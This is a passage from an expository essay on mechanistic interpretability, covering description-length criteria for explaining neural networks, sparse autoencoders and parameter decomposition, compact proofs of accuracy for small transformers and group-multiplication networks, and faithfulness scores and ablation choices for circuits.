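The next two principles concern what a unit does. A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, so finding a property in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the property and see what happens. Even a clear effect doesn't establish the unit's role. When scientists briefly silenced a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song broke down at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted areas downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate. To identify a unit's role, researchers have to say in advance which quantities should change and which should not.

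The fourth principle concerns how single roles fit together. In mice preparing a movement, researchers silenced one side of a motor area, and its activity recovered quickly afterward. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover in time. Evidently, each side could sustain the plan and restore the other. A list of the individual cells' roles would not have revealed this.

Their last principle bears most directly on the choice of a framework. Researchers should look for what stays the same when they change the training run, the task or the size of the model, and then reconsider whether they began with the right units. This is Woodward's stability applied to a specific range of conditions. It goes beyond the tests that quarter-neurons passed, which covered only one system. A unit can behave reliably in one network and have no counterpart in another. Hu and colleagues cite studies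 in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed fairly constant while its components changed. In another case, independently trained SAEs differed in their individual features, but those features lay in the same subspaces. A claim about such a subspace is more likely to hold for another SAE than a claim about any one direction in it.

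## Description length as a criterion

All exact descriptions of a network give the right outputs, but some are much longer than others, and one could prefer the shortest. The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns this preference into a calculation. It develops the idea behind Dennett's test for real patterns by measuring both length and error in bits.

### The two-part code

Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the basic version. Among the candidate hypotheses, choose the H that minimizes

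L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to state the data D to someone who already has H. The second term is the cost of corrections. A hypothesis that predicts the data perfectly needs none.

Suppose the two-neuron network from earlier, which computes |x1 − x2|, receives only whole numbers from 0 to 255. There are 65,536 possible pairs, and each output takes 8 bits to write down. A lookup table of all the outputs takes 524,288 bits and needs no corrections. An empty explanation takes no bits, but its corrections take 524,288. The rule "subtract and drop the sign" takes perhaps a few hundred bits in an ordinary programming language and needs no corrections, so its total is by far the smallest. Leaving out "drop the sign" would shorten the rule slightly, but the rule would then be wrong on the 32,640 pairs where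 x2 is larger, and correcting those at 8 bits each would take 261,120 bits.

Real networks have fractional parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a neural network has to round the parameters to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off. Coarser rounding shortens the hypothesis and lengthens the corrections. Another type of code avoids stating the parameters, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read the explanation.

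Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the same sum to explanations of networks. The first term becomes the complexity of the explanation, and the second becomes the information that the explanation loses. Since researchers have the network's full formula rather than just noisy data about it, they prefer to fix a tolerance for error and look for the least complex explanation within that tolerance. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is brief and true but uninformative, so they also require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what it does.

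### Ten copies of the small network

The accounts of |x1 − x2| by neurons, regions and directions are all so short that their lengths hardly matter. The differences grow when the network does the same thing many times. Take 20 inputs arranged in ten pairs, and a network that adds up the distances within the pairs:

y = |x1 − x2| + |x3 − x4| + … + |x19 − x20|

Either number in each pair can be the larger one, regardless of the other pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. In each region, the network computes an affine map with 20 coefficients. Listing the maps takes 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 numbers, not counting the description of the boundaries. The direction account lists ten directions with 20 coefficients each, or 200 numbers, plus an instruction to sum the sizes of the ten positions. The neuron account takes 400 numbers, because each direction appears twice with opposite signs.

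| Copies | Numbers to list regions | Numbers to list neurons | Numbers to list directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 400 | 200 |
| 20 | 41,943,040 | 1,600 | 800 |

Counting numbers is a rough substitute for counting bits. Every coefficient in the region table is 1 or −1, which takes one bit to store, while each coefficient of the directions can be 1, −1 or 0, so it takes about 1.6 bits. In bits, the region table is about 65 times as long as the list of directions, not 102 times, but the ranking stays the same.

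The ranking can change if the explanation only has to cover inputs that occur. Suppose the data fall in just three regions. In one, the first number is larger in every pair. In another, this is reversed for the first five pairs, and in the third it is reversed for the last five. The region account then needs three maps, which take 60 numbers, and a test for which map applies. The test only has to compare x1 with x2 and x19 with x20. Written as two full directions, it takes 40 numbers, so the region account takes 100 in total and is shorter than the general direction account, which takes 200. If the test had to check all ten boundaries, the region account would take 260 numbers and be the longer one.

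But someone who favors directions can use the same restriction. On these data, the first five differences always share a sign, and so do the last five. The output is therefore the size of the sum of the first five differences plus the size of the sum of the last five, which takes two directions, or 40 numbers. The region account was shorter only because it alone was tailored to the data. It is more likely to be shorter in a network with far more neurons, since three maps of 20 coefficients take 60 numbers however many neurons produce them. Neither tailored account is exact for all inputs, because both fail on an input that reverses only the first pair.

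There is a shorter way to write the full region account too. Label each region with a string of ten signs, where s1 is +1 if x1 is larger than x2 and −1 otherwise, and so on for the other pairs. The map in any region is then

y = s1(x1 − x2) + s2(x3 − x4) + … + s10(x19 − x20)

This formula replaces all 1,024 rows. It contains the same ten directions, and each sign multiplied by its difference is the size of that difference, so the region account has become the direction account. It took 20,480 numbers to list the regions without using the pattern that connects them. A calculation like this therefore compares particular ways of writing an account down, and a long listing counts against a framework only if nobody can find a shorter one in the same units.

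### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Researchers introduced description length into work on SAEs as a replacement for sparsity, the goal of using few dictionary entries per activation vector. Maximizing sparsity favors an enormous dictionary with one entry for every vector.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to think of an SAE as a way of sending activation vectors to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once. After that, each vector requires only a list of which entries are active and how strongly. If L0 entries are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per vector is at most about

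L0 × (B + log₂ D)

The term log₂ D is the number of bits needed to name one of the dictionary's D entries. A bigger dictionary usually allows fewer active entries, but each takes more bits to name, so a dictionary of intermediate size gives the shortest code.

For an SAE on one layer of the language model GPT-2, with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens needs only one active entry. The paper puts this at 13,993 bits, but its formula gives about 2,006, and both figures are higher than the SAE's.

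This comparison makes the SAE look better than it is, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations while the alternatives lose nothing. The figure of 1,405 leaves out the information needed to correct the rest. The comparison also leaves out the dictionaries. This is reasonable for the SAE, whose 25,000 entries the sender reuses over a huge dataset, but not for the dictionary of all sequences, which is a lookup table with too many rows to write down.

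In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the researchers trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and calculated the description length of each. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones with few active entries learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description length. Its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share, which is also how a person might describe the digits.

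The method also gives a rule for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose concepts A and B each occur 10% of the time. An SAE can have one feature for each, or it can have three features that never occur together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has fewer active features on average, so choosing by sparsity would favor splitting. But if A and B are independent, the three features take about 0.95 bits per input and the two features take 0.94, so the code with two features is slightly shorter. If A and B occur together 9% of the time, the two features still take 0.94 bits but the three take only 0.60, so splitting gives the shorter code.

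These results show that description length can be a better criterion than sparsity for choosing among SAEs. They provide less evidence about whether directions are better units than neurons or regions, since all the SAEs in the digit experiment used directions.

### Decomposing the weights

An SAE describes a network's activations. Parameter decomposition applies the same principle to the weights, which perform the computation that produces those activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) accepts that a neuron-by-neuron description is perfectly accurate but objects that it is unnecessarily long. Its method aims to find components that add up to the network's weights. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

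The ten-copy network shows why a network might not need all its weights for a given input. At least half of its 20 neurons are off on any input, and one could shrink the weights leading into them to zero without changing the output.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network stored 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true mechanisms (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 is perfect), though they were about 6% too small. Standard ways of factoring a matrix could not have recovered the 40 mechanisms, because they find no more components than the matrix has dimensions. In another network, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second one. But the method needed a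 lot of computation, because each component was as large as the whole network, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the components much smaller. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A second, trained network predicts how important each part is on a given input. To check the predictions, training shrinks the supposedly unimportant parts by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier test networks and in harder ones where the first method had performed poorly.

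Shrinking components in many combinations is necessary because a lookup table can satisfy the other conditions. For every training input, one could invent a component that produces the right output on that input but has nothing to do with how the network works. Another component, which no input uses, would make the components sum to the network's real weights. Each input would then need only one component, which makes its description very short, so brevity alone does not rule out the lookup table. The lookup table fails when researchers also require the output to remain correct however much each unused component is shrunk, because the invented components interfere with each other.

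*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, searches for the most damaging way to shrink the unimportant parts instead of relying on random choices. VPD split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 regularly used parts, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in a text.

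That description is short, but it needs substantial corrections. When the researchers kept only the parts that VPD marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. The description also failed under a long enough search for damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the outputs differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, and after 320 steps they differed by 40. The researchers argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since a search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that never add up in practice, but they think the method should do considerably better.

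Some newer methods make the task smaller or use more information. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) recovers only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses, which takes much less computation. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions. They narrow the choice by tying each part to an activation feature that it reads or writes. They have applied this method to individual weight matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B.

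All this work depends on deciding which description should be short. Bushnaq and colleagues say they want a short account of the computation, and that the amount of weight used per input is only a proxy for it. The proxy failed in some decompositions, where a single rank-one part, which is about as simple as a part can be, was used in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The researchers added a penalty on frequently used parts to discourage this, but they say a general measure of computational simplicity remains an open problem.

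In the ten-copy network, the region table for all inputs is far longer than the list of directions. On any single input, however, the region account needs only one map, or 20 numbers, while the direction account still uses all ten directions. Someone who minimizes length per input could therefore prefer a different framework from someone who minimizes total length.

### How length depends on the language

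The length of a description depends on the code used to write it, and even a small choice about that code can change which parts a network seems to have. In Braun and colleagues' formula, each active component takes log₂ C bits to identify, plus α bits for each rank-one piece it contains, where C is the number of components and the researcher chooses α.

Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two rank-one pieces are active together on 80 inputs, and the first is active alone on 20 more. Keeping them separate takes 1,800 + 180α bits, while merging them takes 1,000 + 200α. With α = 10, merging gives the shorter description (3,000 bits against 3,600), and the network appears to have one mechanism here. With α = 50, separation gives the shorter description (10,800 against 11,000), and the network appears to have two. Braun and colleagues therefore describe α as setting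 the resolution of the decomposition. If α is zero, everything merges back into the original network.

A theorem from the 1960s, due to Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov, limits how much the language can matter. Let K_A(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces s in programming language A, and K_B(s) the same for language B. If both languages can express any computation, then

K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + c

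where c doesn't depend on s. The proof is simple. Anyone who has a short program in B can run it in A by first writing an interpreter for B, and c is the length of that interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so the two lengths never differ by more than a fixed amount.

A fixed amount of extra length hardly matters when descriptions are very long, but it can determine which of two short descriptions is shorter. The neuron account of the ten-copy network is about 320 bits longer than the direction account, or 40 typed characters. Interpreters for most programming languages are much longer than that, so the theorem does not guarantee that the direction account would still be shorter in another language.

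The theorem also compares the shortest programs for the same object, and the neuron, region and direction accounts all describe the same function. In a language that can express any computation, that function has one shortest length, whatever the starting framework. Labeling regions by their signs was a small example. Researchers can get different lengths for different frameworks only by restricting the language, for instance to tables of affine maps. The theorem doesn't apply to such restricted languages, because a table can't express an interpreter.

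Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the choice of language matters for prediction as well. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that time.

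Description length alone can't determine which vocabulary to start from, because a concept's length depends on the vocabulary used to define it. Defined in terms of "green" and "blue", "grue" is longer because its definition mentions a time. But Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colors. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green", because it means grue before that time and bleen afterward.

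The same problem arises for networks. We could define a function, "diffsum", that returns |x1 − x2| on every input researchers have tested and x1 + x2 on all others. In a language with a single word for diffsum, the claim that the two-neuron network computes diffsum is as short as the correct account.

Rotating the inputs gives a less artificial example. In the ten-copy network, each direction involves only two of the 20 inputs, so naming those inputs and their signs takes about 106 bits for all ten directions. After an arbitrary rotation, each direction generally involves all 20 coordinates, so the ten directions take 1,600 bits at 8 bits per coefficient. One could instead keep the short list and describe the rotation, but a rotation in 20 dimensions takes 190 numbers, or 1,520 bits, which is about as many as the short list saves.

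One response is to use the network's own architecture as the description language. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions than SAEs and similar methods because any combination of the parts it produces is a set of weights that the original architecture could run. An account then can't look short merely because it uses a wider or different architecture to produce the network's behavior. This removes one source of arbitrariness, but researchers still have to choose how to measure the complexity of a part.

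### Short descriptions that people cannot read

A short description can be unreadable, as a compressed file is, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each feature separately, so that an explanation of several features together is the sum of the separate explanations. If the meaning of each feature depended on the others, a person would have to study combinations of features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features contains over 300 million pairs, far too many for anyone to study.

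This requirement excludes some very short codes but still allows features to be arranged in a hierarchy. For example, since all birds are animals, an SAE can first record whether "animal" is active, and record whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is. By their calculation, this always takes fewer bits than using separate features for "bird" and "other animal", and a reader can still follow it. A sparsity criterion would favor the separate features because they are never active together.

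Cao and colleagues provide evidence that equally sparse decompositions can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. They compared their method with VPD on one weight matrix in each of three language models. Both methods used the same total number of parts and an average of 32 per token, so naming the active parts took about the same number of bits. They then gave a language model four text examples on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

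| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts were about as hard to recognize as random groups of examples. The developers of the rival method ran this comparison. The two methods may also have needed different amounts of correction, so their total description lengths were not necessarily equal. Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD's parts about as interpretable as the features of competing methods on the smaller model for which they developed it. Even so, counting active parts could not have predicted the difference in the table.

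How long an explanation is for a person also depends on what they already know. "Add up the distances within the pairs" is a complete explanation of the ten-copy network for anyone who has the concept of distance, and it is much shorter than a list of 200 coefficients. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities, and look for a measure on the network itself that can serve as a proxy for that complexity. Any such measure has to be tested with people, because two explanations with the same number of bits can take very different amounts of work to understand.

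## Proof length as a test of rival explanations

A short explanation may still be of little use. One demanding use is to prove how well a network performs across all possible inputs. Someone who understands the network should be able to do this with less work than it takes to test every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) convert explanations into proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, or a guarantee closer to the true accuracy. Like the two-part code, this criterion weighs brevity against error, but it counts the work of checking a claim about the network instead of the bits needed to state an explanation.

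### How an explanation shortens a proof

The network that adds up the distances within ten pairs of inputs never outputs more than 10 if every input lies between 0 and 1. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs. With the list of regions, we can prove it by checking 1,024 affine maps one at a time. With the ten directions, the proof takes a few lines. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so its size is at most 1, and the ten sizes add up to at most 10.

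A proof by neurons can be just as short, but it can easily give a weaker bound. Each of the 20 neurons is at most 1, so the output is at most 20, which is twice the real maximum. Proving a bound of 10 also requires the fact that the two neurons in a pair are never on together.

All three accounts are exact, so they differ here only in which properties they make easy to prove. A theorem about small changes around one input would instead be easiest to prove from the region table, so proof length can rank frameworks only after someone has chosen the property to prove.

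Gross and colleagues chose accuracy as the property to bound. Each of their proofs consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network of the given architecture, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in one run of the program. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program computes the bound as if the missing part did as much harm as possible. A wrong explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false.

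### From brute force to the mechanism

The researchers tested the method on small transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to run them all and learn the true accuracy. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and wrote 102 proof strategies.

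Each network has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. The head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On the input (10, 40, 25, 30), nearly all the weight goes to 40, so the network outputs 40. A direct path from the last number to the output contributes very little.

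The brute-force proof uses none of this and simply runs the network on every input.

A much shorter proof relies mainly on the architecture. Gross and colleagues showed that the network must be right on (10, 40, 25, 30) if it is right on a set of simpler inputs, such as (10, 40, 10, 30) and (25, 40, 25, 30). Each simpler input keeps the largest and last numbers and contains at most one other value. The program then has to consider at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of values, and it assumes the worst case for their order.

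Shortening the proof further requires using the mechanism. Attention rises so steeply that the exact value of a number far below the largest hardly matters, so the program can group all such numbers and assume the most harmful one. It then checks pairs of values instead of triples. It counts an input as an error if another number comes too close to the largest. In the network that the team examined most closely, this rule alone counted about 6.9% of inputs as errors.

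| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention pattern and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The last step doesn't seem to help, because the work it saves would matter only in larger networks. At this size, most of the remaining work is checking that the head copies numbers correctly, which the researchers could not simplify. They connect this with not knowing how a network with 32 internal dimensions copies 64 different numbers.

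Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser guarantees, but they were also much shorter, and shortening a proof usually loosens its guarantee. A fairer test of whether understanding tightens guarantees, as the method requires, holds the strategy fixed. Some strategies treat the attention pattern as a single rule, "prefer larger numbers". These gave tighter guarantees for networks whose attention followed that rule more closely. The relationship was moderate, explaining about 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

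The guarantee also depends on how cleverly someone writes the proof. A simple way to bound a sum is to find the worst case for each part separately, but one part's worst case might require the last number to be 3 while another's requires it to be 60. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over quantities that barely matter before looking for the worst case. This raised the guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same number of operations. Knowing which quantities barely matter is a kind of understanding, but a researcher could know this and still not think of averaging over them. A low guarantee might therefore reflect a poor explanation or a poor proof.

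### Two accounts of group multiplication

The method's most informative test so far is a dispute over networks that learn to combine rearrangements. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It takes two rearrangements of five items as input and is trained to output which of the 120 possible rearrangements results from doing one after the other. The order matters, since swapping the first two of three items and then the last two gives a different result from making those swaps in the opposite order. The 120 rearrangements form a group called S5, and combining two of them is "multiplication" in that group.

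Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For example, each rotation of a square has a two-by-two matrix, and multiplying the matrices for 90 and 180 degrees gives the matrix for 270 degrees.

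On this account, a network first looks up the matrices for its two inputs and uses its ReLU neurons to multiply them. It then compares the product with every possible answer. For rotations, a candidate's score is 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the candidate and the product. If the product is 270 degrees, the candidate 270 scores 2, the candidates 0 and 180 score 0, and the candidate 90 scores −2, so the right answer has the highest score. For S5, the networks most often used a set of four-by-four matrices and a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps.

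Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for this. In the network they studied most closely, the scores predicted from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the four-by-four product made the network perform worse than random guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They thought the networks used cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave the fifth item in place. Following each of these with the same rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the fifth item to first place.

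In the worked example, a neuron helps to determine whether two rearrangements, applied one after the other, move the fifth item to first place. The first rearrangement moves the fifth item to some place i, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's total for i = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 respectively. The second moves the item in some place j to first place, and contributes the negative of the value for j. The total is zero exactly when i = j, which is when the fifth item ends up in first place.

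A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The pair computes the size of a difference, as the two-neuron network does for |x1 − x2|. A nonzero result rules out all 24 answers that move the fifth item to first place. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and enough such tests leave only one answer.

Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons in their networks followed cosets to some degree. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks trained on S5. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both preserved it, as the coset account predicts. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value improved performance, and they argued that the matrix account could not explain this improvement.

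### An account that covers both

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the matrices permute a small set of vectors, a structure both teams had missed. With four items, one can picture these vectors as the corners of a tetrahedron. Each rearrangement of the items corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. With five items, the simplest version has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

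Write ρ(x) for the matrix of a rearrangement x, and let b and b′ be two of the corners. Up to scale, a neuron computes

ReLU(a·ρ(x⁻¹)b − a·ρ(y)b′)

where y acts first, x acts second, x⁻¹ undoes x, and a is a fixed direction. The second term gives the position along a of the corner to which y moves b′. The first gives the position of the corner that x will move to b. If these are the same corner, the difference is zero, and the combined rearrangement moves b′ to b. This is the coset neuron again, with the numbers from −4 to 4 as the positions of the five corners along a. But ρ(x) and ρ(y) are also the matrices in the account by Chughtai and colleagues.

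Both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the unified account, every ordered pair of corners has a neuron (or a group of neurons that acts as one), and all these neurons use the same direction a. The score of a candidate answer therefore depends only on how it differs from the right answer. Every pair of inputs then works in the same way, so checking one pair is enough to check all 14,400.

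Wu and colleagues turned this into a proof. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealized network and computes the margin by which its right answer beats every wrong one. It then calculates how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. They trained 100 networks on S5 and compared the guarantees:

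| Account | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (run every input) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Matrices alone | no useful guarantee | – |
| Cosets alone | 0% | – |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box, so it doesn't explain how the network multiplies. The coset account doesn't specify which numbers a neuron assigns to the cosets, and many assignments that fit the account would make a poor network. The account also omits the constant that the network adds to each output. Wu and colleagues trained networks without that constant to make the test more favorable to the coset account, but the guarantee was still zero.

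The average was 50.4% because the unified account guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the other half. On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the account. In some, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of corners were missing. Among the 55 that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

These failures are some of the best evidence for the method. All 100 networks had the patterns the two earlier teams had reported, so a researcher who looked only for those patterns would have thought every network was explained. Wu and colleagues discovered that they did not understand some of the networks when they tried and failed to write proofs about them.

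The interventions had been less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to zero after 52. This group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so its networks cannot be using the coset method. Yet the results followed the same pattern. Reversing one sign destroyed accuracy, reversing both preserved it, and taking the absolute value again improved performance. Stander and colleagues' results were consistent with the coset account, but also with others.

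The unified account also explained a finding unrelated to proofs. S5 has two representations by four-by-four matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues could not say why networks learned one much more often than the other. The common one needs at least five corners and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten corners and 100 neurons.

A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters for accuracy, but Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation. They had to decide how to translate the coset account into a program and may have made harsher assumptions than necessary. They were also comparing rival accounts with their own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's favorable assessment of compact proofs isn't fully independent either, since Jaburi worked on this study.

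### Noise that defeats proofs

Even a good explanation leaves small errors, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues measured how large this problem can be in one of their networks, whose attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After they removed the main patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like random noise. The product of these remainders could change the difference between two scores by less than 1.85 (before the network scales the scores down).

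A short proof is supposed to avoid multiplying the matrices in full. One alternative is to find the most that each remainder can stretch any vector, which is about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and multiply these factors. This gives a bound of about 43, but it assumes that each matrix outputs the vector that the next one stretches most. A measure of matrix size that takes less compute gives a bound of 2,732, which is too loose to be useful. A cleverer method reduced the bound to 5.7, still three times the true value.

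Gross and colleagues argue that proofs are often hard to write because the network is not fully understood. That seems right for the copying step, where they could identify what they didn't know. It is less convincing for noise, because they suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors fail to add up across a network's layers. If so, an explanation could include everything worth knowing about a network and still give a poor guarantee.

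Longer inputs are a smaller obstacle than noise. The team trained another 604 networks to find the largest of five, ten or twenty numbers. With twenty numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The proof that checks inputs with at most three distinct numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. But these networks had only one layer and one attention head, and it is not known whether the method can work for much larger networks. The method also requires a precise definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest number but hard for most of what people ask a language model to do.

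The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, does not expect proofs to scale. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal", but considers compact proofs a useful step towards alternatives. As one alternative, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. This could bring the estimate for the four matrices much closer to 1.85. However, the result would no longer be a guarantee, so a mistaken explanation could make a network look better than it is.

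Researchers can also prove the more modest claim that a circuit matches the full network, which doesn't require defining a right answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification tools to find circuits that provably stay faithful to the full network across a continuous range of inputs and a range of values for the parts outside the circuit.

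## Faithfulness scores and the many circuits that pass them

Researchers have so far proved accuracy guarantees only for very small networks. For language models, they usually test an explanation experimentally. They propose a circuit, switch off the rest of the network, and measure how much of the behavior remains. They call the result a faithfulness score.

Much of this work uses a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in the language model GPT-2 small. IOI has since become the standard test case for circuit research.

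### What the scores measure

Let m be the model's preference for the right name, which is the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John". Write m(N) for the full network, m(C) for the network with everything outside the circuit C switched off, and m(∅) for the network with everything switched off. The normalized faithfulness score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A circuit that does no better than the switched-off network scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1. If the preference for the right answer is 4 in the full network, 3.4 in the circuit and 1 with everything switched off, the score is (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.8. Scores above 1 are possible because some parts of a network weaken that preference, and switching them off strengthens it.

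The whole network always scores 1, regardless of the units used to describe it. A faithfulness score is therefore not very informative unless we also know how large the circuit is and whether it leaves anything out. Wang and colleagues added two tests to address this.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the task. Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and either can do the job alone. The circuit {A} scores 1, but it omits the backup. To detect this, researchers remove the same parts K from the circuit and from the full network, and check that

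|m(C without K) − m(N without K)|

is small for every choice of K. The circuit {A} fails, because without A it has nothing left, while the full network carries on with B.

A circuit is minimal if each of its parts matters. Suppose a circuit has two parts, A and B, and either can sustain the behavior without the other. Removing only A changes nothing, but removing A after B destroys the behavior. The minimality test therefore counts a part as mattering if removing it changes the behavior once some set of other parts has been removed.

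Large circuits have too many subsets to check, so later studies often use simpler checks. They remove the whole circuit to see whether the behavior disappears, and report what fraction of the network's connections the circuit contains.

### Three ways to switch something off

To ablate part of a network, researchers have to replace its output with other values, because other parts take that output as input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses its average over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its value on another input, such as a sentence with different names. Zeros can put the network in a state that never normally occurs. The other two methods usually keep it closer to normal, but they preserve any information that is the same on every input.

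A modified version of the two-neuron network shows how much this choice can matter. Add a third neuron, h3, that outputs 4 on every input, and let

y = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 − 4)

The network still returns |x1 − x2|, because the third neuron cancels the −4. On the input (5, 2), the hidden values are 3, 0 and 4, and the output is 3. For resampling, we can take values from the input (1, 2), where they are 0, 1 and 4. For mean ablation, we can average the values on these two inputs. Using the output as m, two possible circuits get the following scores on (5, 2):

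| Circuit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the circuit omits h3, zero ablation leaves a total of 3 − 4, which ReLU turns into 0. The other methods set h3 to 4, so omitting it has no effect. Omitting h2 has no effect under zero ablation, because h2 is already zero on this input. Resampling sets h2 to 1, so the circuit outputs 4 instead of 3 and scores (4 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 1.5.

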